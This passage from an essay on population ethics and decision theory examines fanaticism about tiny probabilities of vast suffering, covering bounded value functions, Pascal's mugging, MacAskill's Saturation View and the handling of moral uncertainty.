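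4. The person therefore knows that the research would overturn the present ranking, whatever it found, but has to keep that ranking until the research is done.

Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. It violates a principle Russell calls Negative Reflection: if one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to a question turned out to be, then it is not better before the answer is known.

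### Russell's criticism

Russell shows that fanaticism violates the same principles. In one game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and 2^*n* people suffer if the first heads comes on toss *n*. There is a 1/2 chance of two victims, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of victims, so the expected number is infinite, although the actual number is always finite. For someone who wants to minimize expected victims, having to play is worse than any result the game could have. For every negative fanatic, there is a game with this property, though the number of victims may have to grow faster.

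A second game, with its own coin, has one more victim in each case: three, five, nine and so on. By stochastic dominance, the first game is better. But the second game always ends with a finite number of victims, and any finite number is better than having to play the first game. The first game is therefore not better given any result of the second, so by Negative Reflection it is not better, which is a contradiction. Anyone who accepts both principles must reject fanaticism, so the Indology argument, which uses both, cannot support fanaticism.

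Fanatics can also end up paying needlessly. Suppose someone is due to play the first game, but will be told the result of the second and offered that result instead. A negative fanatic will accept whatever the result is, which in effect swaps the first game for a worse one. A fanatic who foresees this has a reason to pay to have the offer withdrawn, even though they could keep the first game for free by refusing. Kosonen describes a similar problem for people who are fanatical about gains.

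Separability is inconsistent with stochastic dominance even without fanaticism, if only the number of victims matters. One pair of games consists of two copies of the original, one on Earth and one on a distant planet. The other consists of two milder games, each with one fewer victim in every outcome (one, three, seven and so on). Each milder game is better than the original, so by Separability the milder pair is better than the original pair.

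Russell then links the milder games to the original by tossing one extra coin. If it lands heads, the game on Earth has one victim and the distant game has one less than twice the original number. If it lands tails, the numbers are swapped. Each milder game still has the right probabilities, but together they always have as many victims as the two original games, so the milder pair cannot be better than the original pair.

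A fanatic can answer by restricting Separability to options with finitely many possible outcomes, which is all the table requires. Kosonen mentions another restriction, to cases where the distant events are statistically independent of the choice. Russell reasonably asks what could justify the restriction to finite cases, since the idea that distant events are irrelevant has nothing to do with the number of outcomes. Fanatics also cannot easily dismiss the coin games as unrealistic, because fanaticism itself requires harms of unlimited size.

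Russell concludes that every consistent view is strange, but not that fanaticism is false. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) is more confident that people can reject fanaticism, and argues that the more general difficulties of rejecting it are also problems for fanatics.

Russell proves that anyone who accepts a small set of principles, including Background Independence, must also accept positive fanaticism, negative fanaticism or both. To avoid positive fanaticism, a person might let each additional happy life count for half as much as the one before. Russell models this by giving *n* happy lives a utility of −2^−*n*, which rises from −1 toward 0 without reaching it. This formula satisfies Background Independence, but to keep that property for miserable lives, it has to extend to negative values of *n*, so that 10 miserable lives have a utility of −1,024 and 40 have about −1.1 trillion.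 A one-in-a-trillion chance of 40 miserable lives is then worse than one miserable life for certain. This view therefore avoids positive fanaticism but implies a negative fanaticism far more cautious than expected value theory.

### Tarsney's middle position

Someone can reject fanaticism without accepting the opposite view, that rationality requires people to give only limited weight to tiny probabilities. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that this opposite view is untenable. He points out that real choices usually make a small change to the probability of something that could happen anyway, and rarely create or remove a tiny risk. For example, a donation might lower the probability of an s-risk from 1% to 0.999999%. Tarsney thinks that anyone who refuses to make large sacrifices for a one-in-a-hundred-million chance should also refuse to make them for a change in probability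 of that size.

A refusal of this kind leads a person to accept a series of trades that together make every possible outcome worse. Suppose a person always accepts an additional 1-in-1,000 chance of any catastrophe in return for a guaranteed reduction of one unit of suffering. There are 1,000 equally likely ways the world could be, each with 1,000 units of suffering. The person can remove one unit from all of them by adding 1,001 units to the first. They accept, then accept the same trade for the second, and so on for all 1,000. Each possible world has then lost 1,000 units and gained 1,001. The person regarded every trade as an improvement, but the world is now certain to contain 1,001 units of suffering instead of 1,000.

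Tarsney needs only three very weak premises for this: preferences must not go in a circle, a certain worse outcome is worse than a certain better one, and any outcome could be at least a little worse. Lowering the threshold below which someone ignores changes in probability makes the circle longer but doesn't remove it. Someone who ignores only changes below one in 10^15 would have to make 10^15 trades to complete the circle, and Tarsney concedes that this makes it less troubling.

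He recommends the middle position that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. A person may have no settled preference between the certain loss and the gamble without regarding them as equally good. To avoid the circle, they treat each choice as binding on later ones, so they must refuse the last of the 1,000 trades.

This keeps their choices consistent, but it does little to protect them. After 999 trades, there is a 99.9% chance of 1,002 units of suffering and a 0.1% chance of only one unit. Tarsney accepts that going so far might be unreasonable but does not think it is clearly irrational. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney, 2026) again defends an intermediate view, which permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. On this view, two rational people could agree on every probability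 and amount of suffering and still disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent an s-risk.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A much older proposal is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Tarsney traces it to a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. Wilkinson discusses two modern arguments for it, one of them from Nicholas Smith. Smith argues that people cannot calculate with unlimited precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with zero probability must also let them ignore outcomes with nearly zero probability. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin of error too, and so would each rule after it, until people could ignore every outcome.

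Bradley Monton argues that maximizing expected value gives better results only in the long run, and that a human life is too short for gambles with tiny probabilities. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and that if they all take such gambles, some will succeed. This is a good answer for choices that many people face, such as which charity to support, but a weaker one for a choice about the whole future of civilization, which nobody can repeat.

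A cut-off can also remove one side of the calculation while leaving the other. Suppose there is a 10^−5 chance of a good future worth 10^19, a 10^−7 chance of a bad one worth −10^22, and a value of zero otherwise. The full sum is

10^−5 × 10^19 − 10^−7 × 10^22 = 10^14 − 10^15 = −9 × 10^14.

If the person ignores probabilities below 10^−6, the bad future drops out of the sum, which becomes +10^14. A cut-off of 10^−8 would keep both futures, and one of 10^−4 would remove both. The sign of the result therefore depends on the cut-off, which nobody knows how to choose. If the worst futures are less probable than the best ones, a cut-off tends to make the future look better than it is.

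The result also depends on how people group the possibilities. If they group 20 similar bad futures, each with a probability of 10^−7, the group has a probability of 2 × 10^−6 and stays in the sum. If they split the good future into 20 equally likely versions, each has a probability of 5 × 10^−7 and drops out.

A more careful rule ignores the best and worst results of each option up to a fixed total probability. Tarsney considers this more promising because it does not depend on how outcomes are grouped. But if the limit is one in a million at each end, the rule ignores the whole bad future and only a tenth of the good future's probability. The sum is still positive, even though the rule treats good and bad alike.

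Ignored risks can also add up. If a civilization takes ten million independent risks, each with a 10^−7 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

### Pascal's mugging

The usual reason for ignoring small probabilities is a puzzle that Bostrom called Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal salvation makes it rational to believe in God. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek describes a version in which a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises in return to cast a spell that will prevent the deaths of a quadrillion people in another dimension. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If the chance is lower, he can promise to save more people. He could also threaten to torture a quadrillion people unless he gets the money, and a negative fanatic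 would then have the same reason to pay.

One reply is that bigger promises are less credible. But this helps only if the probability falls at least as fast as the number of people at stake grows, and it is not obvious that a reasonable person's probabilities should fall that fast. A later section discusses the same problem for artificial agents that give simpler hypotheses higher probabilities.

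Kaczmarek contrasts the mugger with a warlord who is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for the same pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week later. Kaczmarek would pay the warlord but not the mugger, even if the expected number of lives saved were the same. A cut-off based on probability alone can't justify treating the two differently. He proposes that people may ignore outlandish possibilities, which could come true only if the world worked in a way they scarcely believe it does. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it wouldn't require a new understanding of nature, as the mugger's interdimensional magic would.

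The proposal explains the difference between the two cases well, but it doesn't protect against long shots in general. A fanatic still has reason to give money to someone who offers a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a disaster by ordinary means.

### Whether s-risks are too improbable to count

S-risks can sound like the mugger's story, since they involve vast numbers of victims in places and times nobody has seen. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that people should not dismiss them on these grounds, and gives four reasons:

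- There are many independent ways in which an s-risk could come about.
- Cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before.
- New technology keeps adding ways to cause harm.
- The future population could be so large that harm to a tiny fraction of it would be astronomical.

The Center doesn't estimate the probability, so its reasons have to show that it is above any sensible cut-off. The first reason resembles Althaus and Gloor's argument from the number of scenarios and shares its weakness, which is that the scenarios are not fully independent. The Center points out that industrial animal farming and permanent tyranny would still be possible even if digital minds were not. But for 20 scenarios to have a combined probability of one in a million, at least one of them must have a probability of at least one in 20 million.

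The argument from past suffering is much stronger than the mugger's, because the only evidence for his story is his word, while factory farming already exists and would only need to expand. S-risks also pass Kaczmarek's test, because space settlement and conscious software are not outlandish on current scientific views. So it seems that a cut-off of one in a million should not exclude s-risks as a group.

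But the same argument does not justify counting the worst s-risks, which may account for most of the expected suffering. A 1% chance of a moderately bad s-risk is no reason to count a hellish future with a one-in-a-billion chance. And people who ignore small changes in probability, rather than small probabilities, can agree that s-risks have a 1% chance and still see no reason to make a donation that lowers it by one in a hundred million. The Center's four reasons are not objections to ignoring small changes, though Tarsney's circle is.

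### Background uncertainty

People who reject fanaticism may still have to accept many of the sacrifices it requires. In the example at the start of this section, neither option stochastically dominates the other, because the gamble could lose nothing or 10^19, while the other option is certain to lose 10^6. Adding uncertainty about the rest of the universe can make one option dominate, as it did with Egypt.

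The certain loss pushes total suffering past a given level only if the total was already within 10^6 of that level. If the background is so uncertain that its probability curve has a spread of 10^18, the chance of this is at most about 3 in 10 trillion. The gamble pushes the total past the level if the disaster happens and the total was not already past it. For a level in the middle of the curve, that chance is nearly 5 in 10 trillion. If the tails of the curve are heavy enough, the gamble is more likely than the certain loss to push the total past any given level, so the certain loss dominates the gamble.

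Tarsney proposes that rationality requires only that people avoid stochastically dominated options, so they may choose either option when neither dominates. He argues that real background uncertainty often has the right shape for dominance, because the value of distant events depends on the number of inhabited planets, which nobody knows even roughly. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney's argument covers a wide range of gambles with probabilities of one in a billion or more, and probably much lower ones too. Kosonen adds that dominance is harder to achieve at smaller probabilities. If the probability of the disaster were 10^−30 instead of 10^−12, the background uncertainty would need a spread of 10^36 instead of 10^18. People could therefore refuse some of the most extreme gambles without being irrational.

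The argument assumes that people should care about the total value of the universe. For someone who cares only about the difference their own choice makes, there is no background to add. The argument also depends on the tails of a probability curve, which nobody can observe, and with thinner tails the certain loss would not dominate. Wilkinson answers that some credence in a heavy-tailed curve is enough, because an average of several curves has tails as heavy as the heaviest among them. This is mathematically correct, but that credence could be very small, and someone who ignores small probabilities would not count it.

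## Limits on how good or bad a future can be

Expected value theory implies fanaticism only if outcomes can be good or bad without limit. Someone who wants to keep the theory but refuse the most extreme gambles can therefore say that value is bounded, meaning that it has a finite upper limit, lower limit or both, no matter how large the world is. Each additional happy life can still make the world better, and each miserable one worse, but the effect shrinks as value approaches the limit.

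A simple bounded function is

*v*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + |*x*|),

where *x* is the total happiness in a world minus the total suffering, and |*x*| is the size of that number without its sign. A world with *x* = 1 has a value of 0.5, one with *x* = 9 has 0.9 and one with *x* = 99 has 0.99, but no amount of happiness brings the value to 1. The negative side mirrors this, so no world is as bad as −1. A one-in-a-trillion chance of anything at all can therefore change an option's expected value by no more than two trillionths.

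This function breaks the chain of small trades that leads to fanaticism. Each trade in the chain multiplies the amount at stake by ten and its probability by 0.999. Starting from *x* = 1, the first three trades are worth making, because they raise *v* from 0.5 to 0.909, 0.990 and 0.999. The fourth would raise it to only 0.9999, a gain of less than 0.1%, which does not make up for the lower probability.

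A bound makes little difference if it is very far away. The last section compared a certain loss of 10^6 with a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10^19. If one unit of *x* stands for 10^6 miserable lives, the certain loss has a value of −0.5 and the gamble about −10^−12, so the gamble is much better. If one unit stands for 10^20 lives, the certain loss has a value of −10^−14 and the gamble about −9 × 10^−14, so the certain loss is better, as in ordinary expected value theory.

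### The whole universe or humanity's part of it

The most natural bounded view applies the function to everything in the universe. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that human choices would then count almost exactly as they do on the total view. Humanity can probably affect only a very small part of the total, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

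Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimate how small a share of the universe humanity could affect. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion of the roughly 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe. The whole universe must be at least 7.7 times larger than the observable part, so humanity could reach at most 1/154 of it. If each of the other 153 parts contains as much happiness as humanity could create, the second half of humanity's contribution adds more than 99% as much value as the first half, whatever the unit of *x*. Twice as much suffering is then almost exactly twice as bad, and tiny chances of enormous harm count for nearly as much as they would without a bound.

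That conclusion depends on the universe having many other inhabitants. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about aliens than about Earth's past, which includes at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals since the dinosaurs died out. That is more than the 10^17 people who would live in the next billion years if the population stayed at its present size, but it is negligible compared with the 10^52 lives that Bostrom thinks a civilization spread through space could support. If humanity is alone, a bound on the value of the whole universe could therefore matter a great deal for the largest futures.

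The curve also bends most sharply around zero, where the universe's total would be if happiness and suffering elsewhere cancelled out. But nobody knows the total elsewhere, and averaging over a wide range of possible totals straightens the curve again.

Ranking worlds by average welfare leads to a similar result. Suppose we can either raise ten billion people from level 1 to level 2 or create a trillion more people at level 1.5. If nobody else exists, raising the ten billion is better, because it brings the average to 2, while creating the new people leaves it below 1.5. But if there are also 10^17 animals at level 0 that neither choice affects, raising the ten billion lifts the overall average by about 10^−7, while creating the new people lifts it by about 1.5 × 10^−5, or 150 times as much. Tarsney and Thomas prove that with a large enough background population, the average view ranks choices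 the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level is the background average. Adopting the average view may therefore not keep astronomical numbers from dominating.

To make the bound matter in practice, a person can apply it only to the difference that humanity makes. Difference-making views evaluate the change one's choice makes, not the value of the whole universe. However, they conflict with stochastic dominance. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a coin toss. The table adapts the example to suffering.

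| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering if nobody helps | 20 | 30 |
| Suffering after steady help | 10 | 20 |
| Suffering after bold help | 20 | 0 |
| Suffering that steady help removes | 10 | 10 |
| Suffering that bold help removes | 0 | 30 |

Bold help leaves an equal chance of 20 or 0 units of suffering, and steady help leaves an equal chance of 20 or 10, so bold help stochastically dominates steady help. But someone who applies *v* to the amount removed scores steady help at *v*(10) = 0.91 and bold help at only half of *v*(30), or 0.48. Since half of *v* is always below 0.5, bold help would score lower than steady help however much suffering it removed on tails.

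When several people have such preferences, their separate choices can also produce a worse result overall. In a version of another example from the same paper, each of two donors chooses between a safe project, which saves two lives but does as much harm as one death, and a risky project, which has an even chance of saving four lives or none. If both choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed. Each donor prefers the safe project, because its value, *v*(1) = 0.5, is greater than the risky project's expected value, *v*(4)/2 = 0.4. Together they achieve a net gain of two lives, whereas two risky projects would have saved four.

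Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences cannot come purely from benevolence, but leave open whether something else could justify them. This seems right, because a person suffering in a distant galaxy does not care whether humanity or someone else is responsible for helping.

A related way to exclude the background is to count only people in one's own causal future, the region of space and time that one's actions could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that two agents who do this can work against each other even if they have the same values and information. Suppose each wants the highest average welfare in their own future. The earlier agent chooses between creating someone at level 0 who will die before the later agent's choice takes effect, and someone at level −1 who will live through it. The later agent then adds either one person at level 6 or three at level 5. With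 nobody else around, the later agent would choose the one person at level 6, but with the unhappy person present, the three people at level 5 give a higher average. The earlier agent therefore creates the unhappy person just to influence that choice. Both agents would have preferred the person at level 0 and the three people at level 5 to this outcome.

### Joint and separate aggregation

A bounded view also has to specify when to combine the good and the bad. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the function to the difference. Separate aggregation applies the function to the good and the bad separately and then adds the two results. The choice between these methods can reverse a ranking, as the first two rows of the table show.

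| World | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of good and 1 of bad | *v*(10) + *v*(−1) = 0.41 | *v*(9) = 0.90 |
| 5 units of good | *v*(5) = 0.83 | *v*(5) = 0.83 |
| 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

With separate aggregation, going from five to ten units of good adds only 0.08, while the first unit of bad subtracts 0.50. The last row is Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk, with each individual counted as one unit. Although this world contains 10^25 unhappy beings, it is close to the best possible world with joint aggregation, but barely better than an empty universe with separate aggregation.

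Moorhouse and MacAskill show how demanding separate aggregation can be. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. If a happy civilization around a single star is already mostly great, then a civilization that has spread to all 10^22 stars within reach is not mostly great if it uses even one part in 10^22 of its resources for something bad. The good contributes almost 1, but the bad amounts to a whole star system's worth and contributes −0.5, so the total is just under 0.5.

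This result depends on how low the ceiling is. If one unit stood for a million star systems, the same flaw would reduce the future's value by only about a millionth. But a happy civilization around one star would then be worth only about a millionth too. Moorhouse and MacAskill were looking for a view on which such a modest utopia is good enough, and separate aggregation is such a view only if the future contains practically nothing bad. The standard is even stricter if suffering has no lower limit. With one unit standing for one star system, a single star system's worth of suffering would then contribute −1 and cancel all the good in the other 10^22.

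Joint aggregation tolerates such flaws, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it has a "scale-tipping" problem. Suppose a million galaxies are full of suffering and enough others are full of happiness to balance them exactly. The total is zero, as in an empty universe. Under joint aggregation, adding one happy civilization around one star raises the future's value to 0.5, halfway to that of the best possible universe, and so makes the future mostly great. Adding a miserable one instead lowers it to −0.5. The total view also counts the balanced galaxies as zero, but on that view one more star system makes almost no difference compared with everything else that could be at stake.

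Some bounded views, such as the variable-value views that Tarsney and Thomas also discuss, avoid this problem. On these views, a world's value is its average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that levels off. One extra star system barely changes the average welfare of millions of galaxies, so it cannot be decisive. But these views also become almost linear when the background population is large, unless they are applied only to humanity's part of the universe.

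Joint aggregation can also favor extinction if there is no limit on how bad a future can be, or if that limit is much further from zero than the limit on how good a future can be. If the best future is worth 1 and the worst −10,000, even a 0.01% chance of the worst cancels out a near-certainty of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the least implausible bounded view may be separate aggregation with no meaningful lower limit. That view gives great weight to preventing s-risks, but someone who adopted a bounded view to escape fanaticism would still face fanaticism about very bad outcomes.

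### The Saturation View

So far the ceiling on value has been a mathematical device. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that MacAskill developed with Tarsney and published in April, offers a reason for having one. On the total view, the best future would consist of countless copies of whichever kind of mind produces the most welfare from given resources. MacAskill thinks a future of the same size with many different kinds of excellent lives would be better, even if those lives were slightly less happy on average. He points out that few people would choose to relive their best moment forever, even if they could never get bored.

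On the Saturation View, the value of an experience depends on how good it is and on how many similar experiences exist. MacAskill pictures all possible kinds of experience as a landscape in the dark. Each good experience lights up its own spot and the area around it, but each additional experience of the same kind adds less light. A world's value is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

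A toy version has nine kinds of experience in a three-by-three grid. Barely good and barely bad experiences go in the middle cell and add welfare only to that cell. An experience in any other cell spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. If a cell receives an amount *x* of positive welfare, its brightness is *x*/(*x* + 1). Negative welfare works the same way but is counted separately.

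For example, suppose good experiences with a total welfare of 8 belong in a corner cell and others with a total of 6 belong in the edge cell next to it. The corner's welfare spreads over four cells, giving each 2 units, and the edge's spreads over six cells, giving each 1. Four cells therefore receive 3 units each (a brightness of 0.75 each) and two receive 1 unit each (a brightness of 0.5 each), for a total brightness of 4. Bad experiences with a total welfare of −4 in another corner give four cells 1 unit each, which subtracts 2 and leaves the world with a value of 2.

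Endless copies of one experience cannot reach a value of 6, because they light at most six cells, while a varied world can approach 9. A world whose only good experiences are barely good cannot reach 1. No number of barely good experiences can therefore make up for a large amount of torture, so the view avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

It also gives a reason for refusing the fourth trade in the fanatic's chain. Once a future contains nearly every kind of good experience, multiplying its welfare by ten can only add near-copies of those experiences. In the full theory, there may be trillions of trillions of kinds of experience, and MacAskill suggests that the value each kind contributes should level off only after an enormous number of near-copies. In ordinary situations, value would therefore add up almost as it does on the total view.

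Critics have questioned both the value of variety and how the theory measures it. According to MacAskill's *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that replacing a uniform world with a varied one can make someone worse off without benefiting anybody. MacAskill replies that variety is a feature of the world as a whole, and that people who value art or nature for its own sake also think a world can be better without being better for anyone. He replies similarly to the objection that the view could favor giving resources to one unusual rich person over sharing them equally. He says this can happen, but only if it adds enough variety, because inequality is never good in itself on his view.

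Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's EA Forum post about the view, asks why barely good experiences should cover only a small part of the landscape, when they might be more varied than very good ones. The draft answers that some experiences, such as creative insight, do not come in barely good forms. It also answers that the landscape is part of the moral theory, so people may shape it to fit their considered judgments. This second answer makes the view consistent but weakens it as an explanation, since anyone who rejects the Very Repugnant Conclusion could shape the landscape to exclude it. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticizes the idea that experience has a fixed landscape.

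Tobias Häberli, another commenter, objects that the value of a deep and happy life can fall almost to zero if enough similar lives exist elsewhere, perhaps in galaxies nobody will ever see. MacAskill answers in his draft that distant beings matter only if their experiences are very similar and very numerous. Häberli finds this insufficient because other objections in population ethics, such as the Repugnant Conclusion, also depend on enormous numbers, and if those cases count against the total view, similar ones should count against its rivals. A reader of MacAskill's responses adds that an infinite universe might already contain unlimited amounts of every kind of experience, which is part of the general problem of infinite worlds.

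### How to count suffering on the Saturation View

MacAskill considers three ways to treat negative value and admits that each has serious problems. The simplest is to let suffering add up without limit, as on the total view, and apply saturation only to happiness. A minor problem is that this doesn't capture his weak intuition that a hell with many different tortures is worse than one where everyone suffers the same torture. More importantly, a person who maximizes expected value would then be "fanatically devoted" to preventing the worst outcomes, because only the value of happiness would have a limit.

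Some people with suffering-focused views might welcome that priority. But it also covers very mild suffering, as MacAskill shows with what he calls the Fanatical Reverse Very Repugnant Conclusion. Compare two options:

- a billion galaxies of suffering, for certain;
- a billion billion galaxies of bliss, for certain, along with a one-in-Graham's-number chance of a very large number of lives that are almost worth living.

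Graham's number has too many digits to write out, even with the whole observable universe to write on. If *N* is the number of barely bad lives, *d* the badness of each and *p* the tiny probability, their expected badness is *pNd*, which exceeds any given finite amount if *N* is large enough. The billion galaxies of suffering are then the better option. The total view has the same implication, so this is no reason to prefer it. But MacAskill designed the Saturation View to avoid such results, and he concedes that accepting them here would undermine much of its motivation.

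The obvious alternative is to let suffering saturate too, with a limit as far below zero as the limit on happiness is above it. This creates what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. In the toy version, suppose there is already so much torture of one kind that four cells have received 999 units each, for a total of −3.996. More torture of this kind can never bring the total below −4, so any further amount lowers it by less than 0.004. A single experience with a welfare of +0.005 in the middle cell adds almost 0.005. Adding any amount of this torture together with that barely good experience would therefore be better than doing nothing.

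Häberli points out that torture is no less bad for the victim because others have suffered in the same way. A commenter on *The Saturation View: Some Responses*, the LessWrong copy of MacAskill's replies, suggests that the view could also make factory farming seem less bad than people often assume, because the animals' experiences are so similar. MacAskill can answer that more suffering of the same kind should add little badness only at astronomical numbers, far above the tens of billions of animals that farms kill each year.

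That answer is less helpful for s-risks, which are astronomical by definition. It may even fail in one of the most discussed cases, a future with vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Because software is easy to copy, those minds could well be near-duplicates, whose suffering the Saturation View would discount most.

Some readers found it implausible that many different tortures are worse than the same amount of a single torture. MacAskill replies that the theory could treat all suffering as a single kind, so that variety would not make a hell any worse. This version avoids the objection but widens another problem, because after enough suffering of any kind, additional suffering of every other kind would also count for little.

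The remaining option is to set the limit on badness further from zero than the limit on goodness. MacAskill finds this natural, since the worst worlds seem worse than the best ones are good. In the toy version, suppose bad experiences count ten times as much, so that value can approach −90 but only +9. If four cells each receive a third of a unit of suffering, each has a brightness of 0.25, and the total badness is 4 × 0.25 × 10 = 10. Happiness can contribute less than 9, so no amount of it can outweigh this suffering.

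MacAskill calls this a weak form of lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism and is unsure whether it is a problem. It differs from an ordinary lexical threshold because a single tortured life is not enough to cross it. In the full theory, that takes a large and varied population of sufferers. Additional suffering still makes little difference to the value of the future near the lower limit, though it takes much more suffering to get there.

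### Fanaticism, cheap suffering or a different rule

The Saturation View is not the only view on which additional suffering can count for very little. MacAskill describes a person who thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering already. They can do nothing, or take an action that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion miserable lives if it is not. Suppose the barely good life has a welfare of 0.01, each miserable life has a welfare of −1, and the existing suffering is −10^15. With the function *v*, the good life adds about 0.01 to the value of the empty universe, while the trillion miserable lives subtract about 10^−18 from the value of the terrible one. Taking the action therefore has a higher expected value than doing nothing.

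MacAskill concludes that people must accept fanaticism, accept that further suffering can matter very little, or stop maximizing expected value. The argument applies to anyone who gives every possible world a single number and maximizes its expectation. If the numbers have no lower limit, negative fanaticism follows. If they have one, some world is so close to it that any further suffering would lower its number by less than one barely good life would raise the number of an empty universe. MacAskill's choice between an empty universe and a terrible one then has the same result.

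Denying that happy lives add any value doesn't avoid the problem, because the example works just as well if the action cures one headache in a nearly empty universe and adds a trillion miserable lives to a terrible one. Strict negative utilitarians who set a limit on how bad the world can be must therefore also give little weight to added suffering when the world is already terrible.

A more promising escape is to apply the limit to the difference one makes, so that existing suffering does not reduce how much new suffering counts. In MacAskill's example, the action then scores about 0.005 − 0.5 = −0.495, so the person will refuse it. However, each additional miserable life still counts for less as the number the person causes grows. Someone whose choice is certain to cause a trillion miserable lives would rather cause a million times as many if this came with a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance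 of causing none. This approach also violates stochastic dominance. MacAskill could reasonably describe it as giving up expected value, since the person no longer maximizes the expected value of the world.

Even if value has no limit, physics may limit how much of it a future can contain. If the worst possible future contained 10^52 miserable lives, a certain loss equivalent to 10^6 such lives would outweigh any chance of that future below 10^−46. Such a limit rules out fanaticism only at probabilities far smaller than those in most examples. The argument also requires certainty about the limit, because even a slight chance of a larger universe allows greater harms.

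Lexical thresholds and ranges of acceptable exchange rates don't assign each world a single number, so for MacAskill's purposes, using them also means giving up expected value in its standard form. The choice he describes therefore covers nearly all the options, but "giving up expected value" includes many different rules, some much less drastic than others. In a footnote to the EA Forum post, he says he finds proposals to ignore small probabilities "very unsatisfying", but this isn't an argument against other rules, such as giving extra weight to the worst outcomes.

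The choice between fanaticism and giving little weight to additional suffering is also a matter of degree. Let *L* be the greatest possible badness, measured in miserable lives, and let the badness of *n* such lives be *Ln*/(*L* + *n*). If *L* is 10^12, a certain loss of 10^6 lives outweighs any chance of harm below about one in a million, however great the harm. But after a trillion miserable lives, the next one counts only a quarter as much as the first. If *L* is 10^20, the trillionth life still has almost its full weight, but chances as small as one in 10^14 can outweigh that loss. Even then, the last of the 10^25 unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example would count about a ten-billionth as much as the first.

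## Choosing when unsure how much bad outcomes weigh

Someone who is unsure how much suffering counts, or whether value has a limit, can divide their confidence among several positions. They might be 80% confident that suffering counts ten times as much as happiness and 20% confident that the two count equally.

Acting on whichever view seems most probable is the simplest policy, but it can mean risking a terrible outcome for a small gain. Rozendal (2019) gives an example in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*. Jenny has 51% confidence in one moral theory and 49% in its rival. On her favorite theory, option A is worth 100 and option B is worth −100, and the rival theory reverses these values. Option C is worth 99 on both. Under this policy Jenny chooses A, which has a 49% chance of being horrific, even though C is almost as good on her favorite theory and excellent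 on the other.

Greaves and Ord (2017) add in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that the most probable theory depends on how a person divides moral views into separate theories. If Jenny split her favorite theory into two slightly different versions, the rival would become her favorite.

Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. They calculate how good an option is on each view, multiply by the person's credence in that view (their degree of confidence in it), and add up the results. Rozendal includes uncertainty about the future in the same formula. The expected moral value is the sum, over every possible future *F* and every moral theory *T*, of

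(probability of *F*) × (credence in *T*) × (value of *F* according to *T*).

For Jenny, this gives 2 for A, −2 for B and 99 for C.

This sum makes sense only if all the theories measure value in the same unit. In the earlier example, survival brings an expected 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views, survival is worth 50 with equal weights and −40 with a tenfold weight on suffering. For the person with 80% confidence in the tenfold weight, the average is

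0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (−40) = −22.

But counting suffering ten times as heavily as happiness is the same as counting happiness a tenth as heavily as suffering. If a unit of suffering is worth the same on both views instead, the tenfold view values survival at 6 − 10 = −4, and the average is

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (−4) = 6.8.

Survival changes from bad to good between the two calculations, although the person's forecasts and moral confidence stay the same. Several philosophers have concluded that nobody can compare amounts of value across moral theories. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that the whole method fails if those philosophers are right.

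### Three views and two options

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill work through a larger example in which a person divides their confidence equally among three utilitarian views. Value has no limits on the first view, upper and lower limits on the second, and only an upper limit on the third. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of the best feasible future at 1 and of extinction at 0 on all three views.

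The person chooses between two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of a "common-sense utopia" and a 5% chance of extinction. The common-sense utopia is a society of a hundred billion happy, free people in and around the solar system. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

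| View | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Bounded above only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average | 0.53 | −3,334 | 0.53 | −332.7 |

The average strongly favors the safety-focused option, but almost all of the difference comes from the view that is bounded only above. The other two views disagree, and together they would slightly favor the upside-focused option. If the person split their remaining credence equally between those two, the upside-focused option would win only if their credence in the view bounded only above were less than about one in 5,300. Averaging over moral views can therefore lead to a new kind of fanaticism, in which an improbable moral theory outweighs all the others because the values it assigns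 are so large.

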